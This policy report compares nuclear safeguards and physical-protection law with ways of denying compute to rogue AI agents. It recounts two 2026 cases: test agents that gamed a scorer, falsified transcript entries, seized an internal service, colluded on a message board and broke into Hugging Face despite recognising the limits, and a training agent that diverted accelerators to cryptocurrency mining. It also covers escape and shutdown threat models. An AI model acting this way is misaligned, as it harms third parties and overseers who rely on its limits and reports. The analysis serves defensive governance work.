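# Nuclear security against nonstate actors as a model for denying compute to rogue AI

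## Nuclear security and the ways an AI agent can obtain compute

Nuclear security means keeping nuclear material and plants from people who have no right to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines it as preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and illegal transfer, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security*. IAEA safeguards are a separate activity, in which the agency uses inspections and bookkeeping to check that governments do not turn civilian material into weapons.

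Writers on AI policy have borrowed from both. Advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power, or compute, and the specialised chips that supply it are physical goods, which officials can count and withhold somewhat as they do with uranium. These writers mostly had governments, companies or terrorist groups in mind. A rogue agent is a different sort of adversary, an AI system that uses software tools to act in ways its developer or operator did not authorise, whatever the cause. Which part of nuclear control should people copy to deny compute to such a system?

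### Two adversaries

A state may lawfully hold uranium or plutonium in a declared plant and divert some of it to a bomb programme. A nonstate actor may instead steal the material, sabotage the plant, or buy what they need on a black market. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, distinguish these threats by who owns the plant. When IAEA inspectors visit a plant, the possible cheat is the government that owns it, employs its staff and built its fence. In domestic protection, the owner is the defender, and the adversary is an outsider or a disloyal insider. Johnston and Maerli therefore object to using equipment designed for one job in the other, since a fence that stops thieves does not help inspectors detect cheating by the government that built it.

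Safeguards and security also work on different timescales. Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs note in *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security* that safeguards inspectors look for the loss of a weapon-relevant amount. They measure timely detection in months because a state needs a long time to build a weapons programme. Managers guarding a plant against theft have to notice missing grams quickly, so they divide the site into many small accounting areas, each with one responsible person, while the IAEA may treat a whole site as one area. They also add controls on daily work, such as a rule that nobody handles material alone. If material is lost, they must recover it, whereas the IAEA only has to make a statement about what the state has done.

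The main instruments line up with the two adversaries roughly as follows.

- IAEA safeguards deal with the state that diverts its own material.
- The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material deals with thieves: its text, in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Security* (2026), obliges states to guard material in international transport and to punish theft, robbery and embezzlement.
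- A 2005 amendment, in force since 8 May 2016 according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, extends protection to nuclear facilities and so takes in the saboteur.
- Insider rules, such as vetting and the ban on working alone, deal with the employee who has a pass.
- United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, deals with nonstate actors by requiring every state to account for, secure and physically protect such material.
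- Export controls deal with the supplier and the middleman; governments tightened them after the exposure of the network through which the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan sold enrichment technology.

The last case blurs the division, since Khan's network was a private business whose customers were states.

### Chips, weights and agents

AI companies run their systems on accelerators, chips built to do the arithmetic of AI far faster than ordinary processors. They install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with heavy electricity supply and cooling. A convenient unit of compute use is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator running for one hour.

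To train a model, a developer uses accelerators to process a very large body of data and adjust a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished file of weights is, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who has the file and enough accelerators can run it. Running a model takes much less compute than training it. An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it write and execute programs, open network connections and, if it has the right credentials, start jobs on other machines or spend money. An agent needs accelerators to run at all, and it may use more of them for whatever else it is doing.

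*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total because it covers only sites big enough to confirm from public sources. Satellite surveillance may miss data centres that draw less than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run roughly 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator. Outsiders thus know more about who owns the chips than about where they are, and they can't determine from this information what the chips are computing.

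### Four kinds of access

An agent can obtain compute in four ways, which differ in whose machines it uses and what the owner agreed to. This classification is original to this report.

- Assigned compute is compute the owner gave the agent for a task, which the agent then uses for something unauthorised. A company gives an agent 64 accelerators for a weekend to improve a translation model, and the agent spends part of the time probing other firms' networks.
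- Misappropriated compute is the owner's own machines, used by the agent for jobs the owner never approved. The same agent finds a password for the company's scheduling software and queues work on accelerators that belong to another department.
- Rented compute is compute the agent pays for, directly or through a person or company. The agent opens an account with a cloud provider, or hires a freelancer to open one.
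- Hijacked compute is other people's machines that the agent has broken into. The agent exploits a flaw in a university's cluster and runs its programs there at night.

Whether compute counts as assigned or misappropriated depends on how precisely the owner set limits on its use, and many owners will have set them loosely. An agent that pays a provider with stolen money is still renting compute, because the provider agreed to the sale, while an agent that logs in to a stranger's cloud account is hijacking it.

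"Legitimately held" compute covers the assigned and misappropriated kinds, where the machines belong to a lawful owner and never leave the premises. It often covers rented compute too, since a rental contract can look lawful when the provider is a real business, the bill is paid, and the paperwork doesn't show that software is giving the instructions. Only hijacking is recognizable as a break-in from the start. In 2026, AI developers reported incidents in which their own agents misused the legitimately held compute they were running on.

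Johnston and Maerli's question about ownership helps to classify these cases. An agent inside its developer's data centre does not own the building and is working against the owner's interests, so it resembles a disloyal insider much more than a state that diverts nuclear material. If the developer ordered the forbidden work, the agent would not be rogue in the sense used here, and inspecting the developer would be the right remedy.

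However, their assumption that a nonstate adversary has modest means applies poorly to rogue AI. They estimate that a state can command between a million and a billion times more people and money than an individual or small group. But an AI agent that can start more copies of itself on its owner's accelerators uses the resources of the facility it is supposed to serve, so the size of the threat depends partly on the size of the facility.

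Published work on rogue agents is more useful on rented and hijacked compute. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that services a rogue system might use, such as cloud providers, online financial services and freelance marketplaces, should strictly identify customers or require proof that they are human. It treats shutdown as fairly straightforward while the system stays inside data centres, but shutdown may not be technically feasible once copies are running on personal computers and other scattered machines.

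### From uranium to "compute security"

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, for four reasons. Large installations are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because a supplier can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Compute is also quantifiable, and a handful of companies dominate its supply chain. The paper suggested that this concentration might even make compute easier to control than nuclear technology, since each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making a chip depend on a single firm.

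In an appendix, they compared the two production lines. Miners and enrichment plants turn ore into low or highly enriched uranium, much as chip factories and training runs turn raw materials into a model below or above some level of capability. They acknowledged that the comparison fails in places. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. The material being processed is data. Chips emit no radiation for a border detector to find. Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow range of uses, so its presence is some evidence of purpose, whereas a capable model can serve almost any purpose. They also found no nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, which anybody can copy.

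The correction about centrifuges matters a good deal for rogue agents. Stolen uranium leaves a gap in the inventory, but an accelerator that ran an unauthorised job overnight is still in its rack in the morning. Only accelerator-hours have been lost, so an inventory of chips will not show the loss, though a record of jobs might.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) turned the comparison into a policy by proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". They called the policy compute security, which means making sure that chips go to legitimate actors for legitimate purposes. Their "rogue actors" are terrorist groups and small pariah states. The policy has two layers.

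The first layer is export control. A seller of high-end chips would apply for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation. Officials would visit sites to check the chips present against those declared, helped by cameras that reveal tampering, and would verify the disposal of chips declared obsolete. The second layer is in the firmware, the chip's low-level software. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays, accurately enough to identify the country, and switch itself off if it had moved somewhere unauthorised. It could also require a fresh cryptographic authorisation at intervals and stop working without one. The firmware could also limit which other chips it connects to, or whether it may be used for training.

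Suppose governments adopted all of these measures and an agent in a licensed 10-megawatt data centre diverted 1 per cent of the centre's capacity. The agent would have the equivalent of 100 accelerators running around the clock, or 2,400 accelerator-hours a day. The licence would still be valid, the cameras would show every rack in place, location checks would place each chip in the right country, and the chips' authorisations would renew on schedule. The limits on networking and training might hinder the agent if its job needed an arrangement of chips that the owner was not permitted to use. Withholding authorisation would also stop the job, but only after somebody had discovered it.

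This is a limit of scope, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not claim otherwise. They describe an "unleashed" agent that steals money and spreads copies of itself across scattered data centres, but they deal with loss of control separately, under AI security. Their remedies for it are training methods that shape the model's behaviour, isolation from outside networks, and monitoring. Compute security covers whether chips reached a legitimate actor, but not what to do about an agent already inside that actor's systems.

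Proposals for international AI agreements have a similar focus. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them, using categories that cover unregistered chips, hidden facilities, and monitored facilities that break the rules. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, the characteristic tool of safeguards. Only two include customer identification by compute providers. Inspectors who watched workloads closely might find a rogue agent's job, but they would be there to check on the facility's owner.

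### The test for each instrument

Critics have long doubted that nuclear precedents suit AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from one field for the other and collected the usual objections, which are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the development. The last objection matters because nuclear safeguards inspect states, while the lawful holder of accelerators is usually a company. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, because finding out that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The comparison must be specific enough to reveal such a failure, which means asking of every instrument whom it binds, what it monitors and when it acts.

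IAEA safeguards bind states. They track quantities of declared material and detect a diversion within months. Accounting for security purposes, as Larsen and colleagues describe it, binds the plant operator. It tracks small amounts of material where people handle them and is meant to detect a theft while the thief can still be caught. Compute security binds chip sellers and owners. It tracks where chips are and applies mainly when a chip is sold or moved.

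Treaties and criminal penalties work on people and institutions, so none of these instruments binds the agent, and probably none could. In practice, they need to bind someone who can stop it. That is the owner for assigned and misappropriated compute, the provider for rented compute, and the victim for hijacked compute. Instruments that track physical objects will also miss any misuse that doesn't move one. Recovery is harder for compute than for uranium. Police can return a stolen kilogram of uranium to the vault, but nobody can recover an accelerator-hour, and whatever the agent computed in that hour, including a copy of its own weights sent elsewhere, may outlast the shutdown.

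## Two cases of AI agents misusing their developers' compute

Two incidents can serve as test cases for the nuclear instruments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own machines broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. About half a year earlier, researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had reported that an agent diverted training accelerators to cryptocurrency mining. OpenAI and outside investigators published long accounts of the first incident, but the evidence for the second is about a page of a technical paper.

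### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the test ran in a sandbox, an environment OpenAI meant to keep separate from the internet and from its own infrastructure. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, and on an unreleased research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

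Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined it. The research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

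METR inferred the motive from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. Many ExploitGym tasks (30 to 40 per cent, its designers estimate) are accidentally impossible because the specified flaw can't be exploited. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to get a pass from the automated scorer instead. Within hours they had worked out the flags without doing the tasks, but they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and less for the answers, which Fortune (2026) had said in July they were seeking. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected.

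The figures in this account are more certain than the claims about motives. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

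METR found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments aimed at the scorer. A record of jobs is therefore reliable evidence of misuse only if the agents cannot alter it.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's report makes it possible to follow what the company knew at each stage.

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal software service, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May.
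- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had brought the shared service down, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
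- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which cut off their access on the 13th.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July, an alert drew OpenAI's attention to unusual activity in its own infrastructure. On 20 July, its investigators found that credentials its agents had collected matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and they connected the two incidents.

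The victim therefore noticed the attack before the owner of the attacking machines did. An alert about a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems led the company to connect the attack to its machines nine days after it began. Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, though perhaps later.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It added that its incident response leaders did not realise in early July how significant the message board was.

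The 27 June alert is the most useful detail to compare with nuclear security. The monitoring tool worked and the responders correctly identified the source, but they let the run continue. A test of hacking ability produces traffic that looks like hacking, so tracing an alert to an approved test can make the alert seem harmless. The responders needed a rule about which activity was outside the test's limits and the authority to stop the test when they saw it, neither of which better sensors would have provided.

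### Where the weights were

During the attack, the agents' commands ran on Hugging Face's servers, but the models that generated those commands ran on OpenAI's compute. So Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, while OpenAI could have ended the whole operation by switching off the machines that held the weights.

In an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball calls the OpenAI agents rogue but not "sovereign", because they did not copy their weights elsewhere or try to obtain replacement compute. A sovereign agent in his sense pays for its own compute and can move between providers, so there is no single place where someone can shut it down. Ball considers such agents inevitable, but this is a forecast about more capable systems, and the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence for it because the agents showed no sign of trying to survive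 a shutdown.

METR had reached a compatible conclusion in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It judged that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

OpenAI took some time to shut everything down, even though the weights were on its own premises. It stopped the active ExploitGym runs and began blocking the test soon after the alert. By 23 July it had reported shutting down the research model's whole family and had locked up the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), which had been handling only a little traffic. Cutting the power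 to a machine is quick, but the owner first has to know which machines are running the model. A company that keeps many versions of a model for research may need an inventory of running copies as much as an inventory of chips.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

The second case comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), the Alibaba-affiliated team's paper about the open-source agent ROME and the software used to train it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* dates its release to 31 December 2025. The paper is mostly about training methods, and it describes the incident in a passage on preparing safety data.

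One morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it. In one episode, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The researchers also reported that it had diverted accelerator capacity from training to mining, although no prompt had asked for mining and the tasks didn't require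 it.

The researchers did not report how much the agent mined, for how long, on how many accelerators, or who would have received the proceeds. It is also unclear which model was responsible. The passage begins with the generation of sample runs, and the team generated many of ROME's training samples with other strong models, including Claude and a large Qwen model. But the same passage attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage in which software rewards a model for successful results.

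Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wider attention in March, but neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered its questions. According to a post on X that readers took for Alibaba's reply, a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use had simulated a miner inside an isolated sandbox without affecting anything outside. This account is hard to reconcile with the outgoing traffic and connection to an external address described in the paper. The paper is genuine and contains the claim, but no outsider appears to have verified the event, so this case should carry much less weight than the Hugging Face case.

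The researchers wrote that their first warning came from the firewall, not from their training measurements. A program that mines for money normally has to communicate with the outside world, and if the account is accurate, this traffic alerted the team, not the loss of accelerator-hours that a rule for denying compute would be meant to prevent. An agent that used the same accelerators for a job with no outgoing traffic might not have set off the alarm.

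### Classifying the two cases

The Hugging Face attack involved three of the four kinds of access, as the table shows.

| Kind of access | Hugging Face attack | Mining case |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | OpenAI's compute for running the tests, which the agents used to plan and direct the attack | Possible, if the agent's sandbox included accelerators for its tasks |
| Misappropriated | OpenAI's research servers, on which agents gained administrator rights | Accelerators provided for training, which the agent used for mining |
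| Rented | None reported | None reported |
| Hijacked | 41 of the workers that process datasets on Hugging Face's servers, and another customer's container at the cloud company Modal | None reported |

In the first case, the compute assigned to the agents mattered most, because they could not have done anything without it. The hijacked machines extended their reach, but there is no sign that the agents ran copies of the models on them. Better protection at Hugging Face would have prevented much of the harm, but the agents would still have been running at OpenAI, where they were also attacking OpenAI's own systems.

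The agents got into the Modal container by breaking into the application of a legitimate customer who had rented it, rather than renting it themselves. Modal would have learned nothing about the agents even from a perfect check of the customer's identity.

The mining case best fits the category of misappropriated compute. The team described the accelerators as training capacity, and nothing suggests that it gave the agent permission to start jobs on them. But this classification depends on how the team had divided its machines, which the paper doesn't explain in enough detail to be certain.

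### The dispute over "rogue"

Some commentators think "rogue" is the wrong word for these systems. Live Science objected that ROME did not consciously decide to mine, and attributed the mining to training that rewards results. Fortune described OpenAI's agents as just completing a task. On this view, developers should have expected the behaviour, because they rewarded software for getting results and specified the limits badly.

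Much in the OpenAI case supports this. The company unintentionally gave agents impossible tasks, and it had trained the main model to persist and collaborate. It had also given agents shared credentials for the software service, which they used to build the first message board in May without exploiting any flaw. Agents on the July board received requests from other agents, and METR thought they might have taken these for instructions.

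However, METR's evidence counts against the idea that the limits were simply unclear. Each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. In their chains of thought, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined it anyway to help the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In this case at least, bad specification is a better explanation for the agents' motive to cheat than for their decision to ignore a limit they had recognised. There isn't enough published evidence to tell whether the same is true of the mining case.

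The definition of a rogue agent used here covers both explanations because it doesn't depend on why the agent misuses compute. An owner can cut off compute without knowing the cause, but they do need to have decided which uses are authorised. If the limits were vague, the owner should state them precisely enough for staff and software to check, for example by allowing 64 accelerators for one named job until Sunday night. If the agent disregards clear limits, the machines have to enforce them whether or not the agent cooperates.

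The choice of word may also affect who takes responsibility. A developer whose agent "went rogue" sounds like the victim of a theft, while one that set poor limits sounds more like a plant operator who left the vault open. Nuclear material accounting for security purposes places duties on the operator either way, and a rule for compute could place similar duties on the owner of the machines.

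## IAEA safeguards against diversion by states

Governments set up the best-known system of nuclear bookkeeping to catch one another diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Each signs an agreement with the IAEA based on a common template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Many proposals for international control of AI chips resemble this system.

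### From declaration to conclusion

The state first declares all the nuclear material that the agreement covers in an initial report, which it sends to the agency within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agreement does not cover ore in mines, and the state can ask to exempt small amounts of material, such as about a kilogram in total of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The state also gives the agency the design of each plant so that the agency can decide where to measure.

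The state then has to run a national system of accounts. The system divides plants into material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator records each receipt, shipment and measurement, and keeps the records for at least five years. The state reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking.

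Inspectors check these reports against the plant. They read the operator's records, take their own measurements and samples, and test the operator's instruments. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. Under the template, accounting is the fundamental measure, and seals and cameras are important additions.

Finally, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area and how accurate that figure is. It also publishes yearly conclusions about whether states have kept their commitments. If it can't verify that a state has diverted no material, its Board of Governors, a body of member states, can report the matter to the UN Security Council.

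The weak point of this arrangement was its reliance on what the state chose to declare. Inspectors concentrated on declared sites and largely missed the extensive secret programme that came to light in Iraq in 1991, as Allison and Herzog recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. For those states, the agency can go beyond checking the declaration and conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary calls the "broader conclusion".

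### How much material, and how soon

The template defines the aim of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", so the IAEA has to put numbers on "timely" and "significant". Diversion includes removal "for purposes unknown", so the agency doesn't have to prove that a state is building a bomb.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The timeliness goals are based roughly on conversion time, the time a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. The goals below come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary. The agency may set longer timeliness goals for a state where it has found no sign of hidden activity.

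| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (unused) | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

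For the most dangerous materials, the IAEA's target time for detecting a diversion is longer than the time needed to convert the material into the metal parts of a bomb. A well-prepared state could therefore have those parts before the agency was due to detect the diversion, although it would still have to assemble them.

Critics also dispute the quantities. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues for cutting the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg.

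The IAEA hasn't always met even its existing goals. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2017), in 2000 it met the quantity goal at 88 per cent of 276 facilities with material directly usable in weapons, and the timeliness goals at 85 per cent. These percentages measure whether inspectors completed the required checks, not how often they would have missed a real diversion.

### The material balance

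The central calculation is simple:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

A positive result means that the plant holds less material than its records imply. If the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other number needs investigating. Plants that process powders, liquids and gases almost never get zero, because their operators have to weigh and sample the material, and some of it sticks to pipes and filters.

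Take a hypothetical plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. It starts the year with 400 kg, receives 5,000 kg, ships 4,900 kg and measures 480 kg at the end:

400 + 5,000 − 4,900 − 480 = 20 kg

Twenty kilograms is two and a half significant quantities. But the IAEA expects measurement error at this type of plant to have a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, which is 50 kg when applied to 5,000 kg. A plant that had lost nothing would therefore still show a shortfall of 20 kg or more in about one year out of three.

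The agency usually sets its statistical tests so that false alarms occur no more than 5 per cent of the time. At this plant, that means raising an alarm only when about 82 kg appears to be missing. If someone had actually removed 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 7 per cent, barely above the false-alarm rate. The loss would have to be about 146 kg, or 18 significant quantities, for the chance of detection to reach 90 per cent, which the agency counts as high. Accounting alone could detect an 8 kg loss with the same probability only if the plant handled no more than about 270 kg a year.

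Balancing the accounts more often makes sudden losses easier to detect. With monthly balances and the same percentage error, the standard deviation would fall to about 4 kg, and inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a sudden loss of about 12 kg. But a thief or government can take a little each month instead. Some errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, also recur every month and don't average out. Seals and cameras help because they can reveal a removal without anyone weighing the plutonium.

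### What safeguards do about theft

States are responsible for physical protection. The IAEA has no guards and doesn't pursue thieves. According to its *Combatting Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*, the agency's role in nuclear security is to strengthen states' ability to prevent, detect and respond to such crimes, and to offer guidance and technical help on request.

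The operator records a theft in the safeguards accounts as a change in stock, under "other loss", a heading that also covers material lost in accidents. The state must send a special report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount, or if containment has unexpectedly changed so that somebody could remove material without authorisation. Inspectors may then come to verify the report, but the police are responsible for finding the material.

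Timely warning also assumes that the culprit is a government. If the agency catches a state early, other states have time to pressure it before it has a weapon. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* points out that this reasoning doesn't directly apply to terrorists, who are immune to political pressure and may evade capture for a long time after escaping with the material.

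Safeguards do help indirectly against theft. A state can't report a balance to the agency unless its operators know what they have, and comparing the shipper's figures with the receiver's can expose material that disappeared on the way. In a guide for states, the IAEA says that effective cooperation on safeguards reduces the risk of unauthorised use. Security Council Resolution 1540 later required all states to account for such material. The accounts are less useful against small thefts, because an employee who took a few grams from the hypothetical plant would leave no visible trace in its annual balance.

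### A safeguards system for compute

Proposals for AI reproduce most of these steps. Hatz cites a 2023 proposal by Altman and colleagues for an international oversight body similar to the IAEA. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, compulsory reports from developers and cloud providers on training compute, and privacy-preserving workload monitoring. They present these as options and disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

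In such a system, the register would take the place of the state's initial declaration, and the training reports would take the place of the operator's accounts. States and companies would file both, and inspectors would look for signs that they were lying.

Counting chips would be easier than weighing plutonium. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators is like a store of sealed fuel assemblies, so the difference between the recorded and counted totals should be exactly zero. A register could therefore be quite good at detecting stolen or smuggled chips, but it would not detect misuse that leaves the chips in place. That would require a record of the jobs run on them.

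If a system like this had existed in July 2026 and OpenAI had complied with every rule, inspectors counting the accelerators would have found them all. Reports on large training runs would have covered the research model's training, but the agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of finished models. Workload monitoring might have shown thousands of agents running, which is what OpenAI intended. If the reporting deadlines had matched the nuclear ones, the July report could have arrived as late as the end of August, more than six weeks after Hugging Face had cut off the intruders.

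Verification of training runs would work better against an agent that trained a new model on its owner's machines without the owner's knowledge. If the run were large enough to attract attention, inspectors would see what looked like undeclared training and question the owner, who would then discover what the agent had done.

Under a hypothetical rule, owners would have to declare any training run above a million accelerator-hours. At 2,400 accelerator-hours a day, the agent in the earlier example of a licensed data centre would take almost 14 months to reach that threshold. If it only ran copies of an existing model, it might never do anything that counted as training. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute from governance, partly to protect privacy. That makes sense if the worry is a company or state training a very powerful model, but a rogue agent can do damage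 with much less compute.

The register would add little for rented compute, because it would identify the provider who owns the chips, not the customer using them. It would be somewhat more useful for hijacked compute, because investigators who had traced an attack to particular machines could use it to find out whom to call.

The special report seems more useful than the routine ones. On 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken over an internal service. Under a compute version of the nuclear rule, the takeover could count as an unexpected change in containment. OpenAI would then have had to report it without delay, whether or not its incident leaders grasped how serious it was. The report alone wouldn't have stopped the agents. Its recipient would have needed the authority to make OpenAI halt the tests, or at least enough influence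 to persuade it.

### Whether the register has to come first

Defenders of a chip register can accept these limits but reply that every other measure depends on having one. On this view, a government can't make owners monitor their agents or make providers identify their customers until it knows who has the chips, and it can't inspect a data centre it doesn't know about. The nuclear experience partly supports this argument. The IAEA bases its checks on each state's own accounts, and in Iraq it had no accounts for the sites that mattered most. Outsiders also have only patchy knowledge of where AI chips are, so without a register regulators would depend heavily on owners coming forward.

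The reply is fairly convincing for measures that a government imposes from outside, but less so for controls inside the owner's own systems. OpenAI didn't need an international register to find the machines running its research model. Cloud providers already know which chips they rent out, and a law could require every seller of compute to identify its customers even if the chips were unregistered. A register limited to large data centres would also miss personal computers, where scattered copies of an agent might end up.

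There is also a political difficulty, because the companies in the two 2026 cases, OpenAI and Alibaba, are based in the United States and China, which the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The treaty doesn't oblige these states to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Under their voluntary agreements, the IAEA selects facilities from a list that the government provides. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's 2024 conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states covered only material in selected facilities. It found that this material had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allow. A chip register on those terms would let the two governments decide which of their data centres inspectors could see.

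Negotiating anything stricter could take years. A government worried mainly about rogue agents could start sooner by placing duties on the large owners and cloud providers it already knows about, then extend those duties to others as they are added to the register.

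## The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material

The duty to guard nuclear material against thieves comes from a separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which governments amended in 2005. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone* (2025), the Convention and its Amendment are the only legally binding international commitments on the physical protection of civilian nuclear material and plants.

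### From shipments to whole plants

Representatives of 58 states negotiated the original text of the IAEA's *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980), which took effect in 1987. The original text's protection standards apply only to material travelling between countries. For example, a state may not export nuclear material until it has received assurances that the shipment will have the level of protection the Convention sets for that type and amount of material.

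The criminal provisions also cover material that never leaves the country. States must punish theft, robbery, embezzlement and threats involving nuclear material. A state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite them or pass the case to its own prosecutors, so a thief can't find refuge in another member state. But the 1980 text left each government to decide how to guard its own plants.

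The 2005 Amendment closed that gap. The amended *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) requires each state to protect material in use, storage and transport against theft. Each state must also be ready to find and recover missing material quickly, protect plants against sabotage, and limit the release of radiation if sabotage succeeds. The Amendment also added offences, including smuggling nuclear material across a border, attacking a plant, and organising or directing others to commit such crimes.

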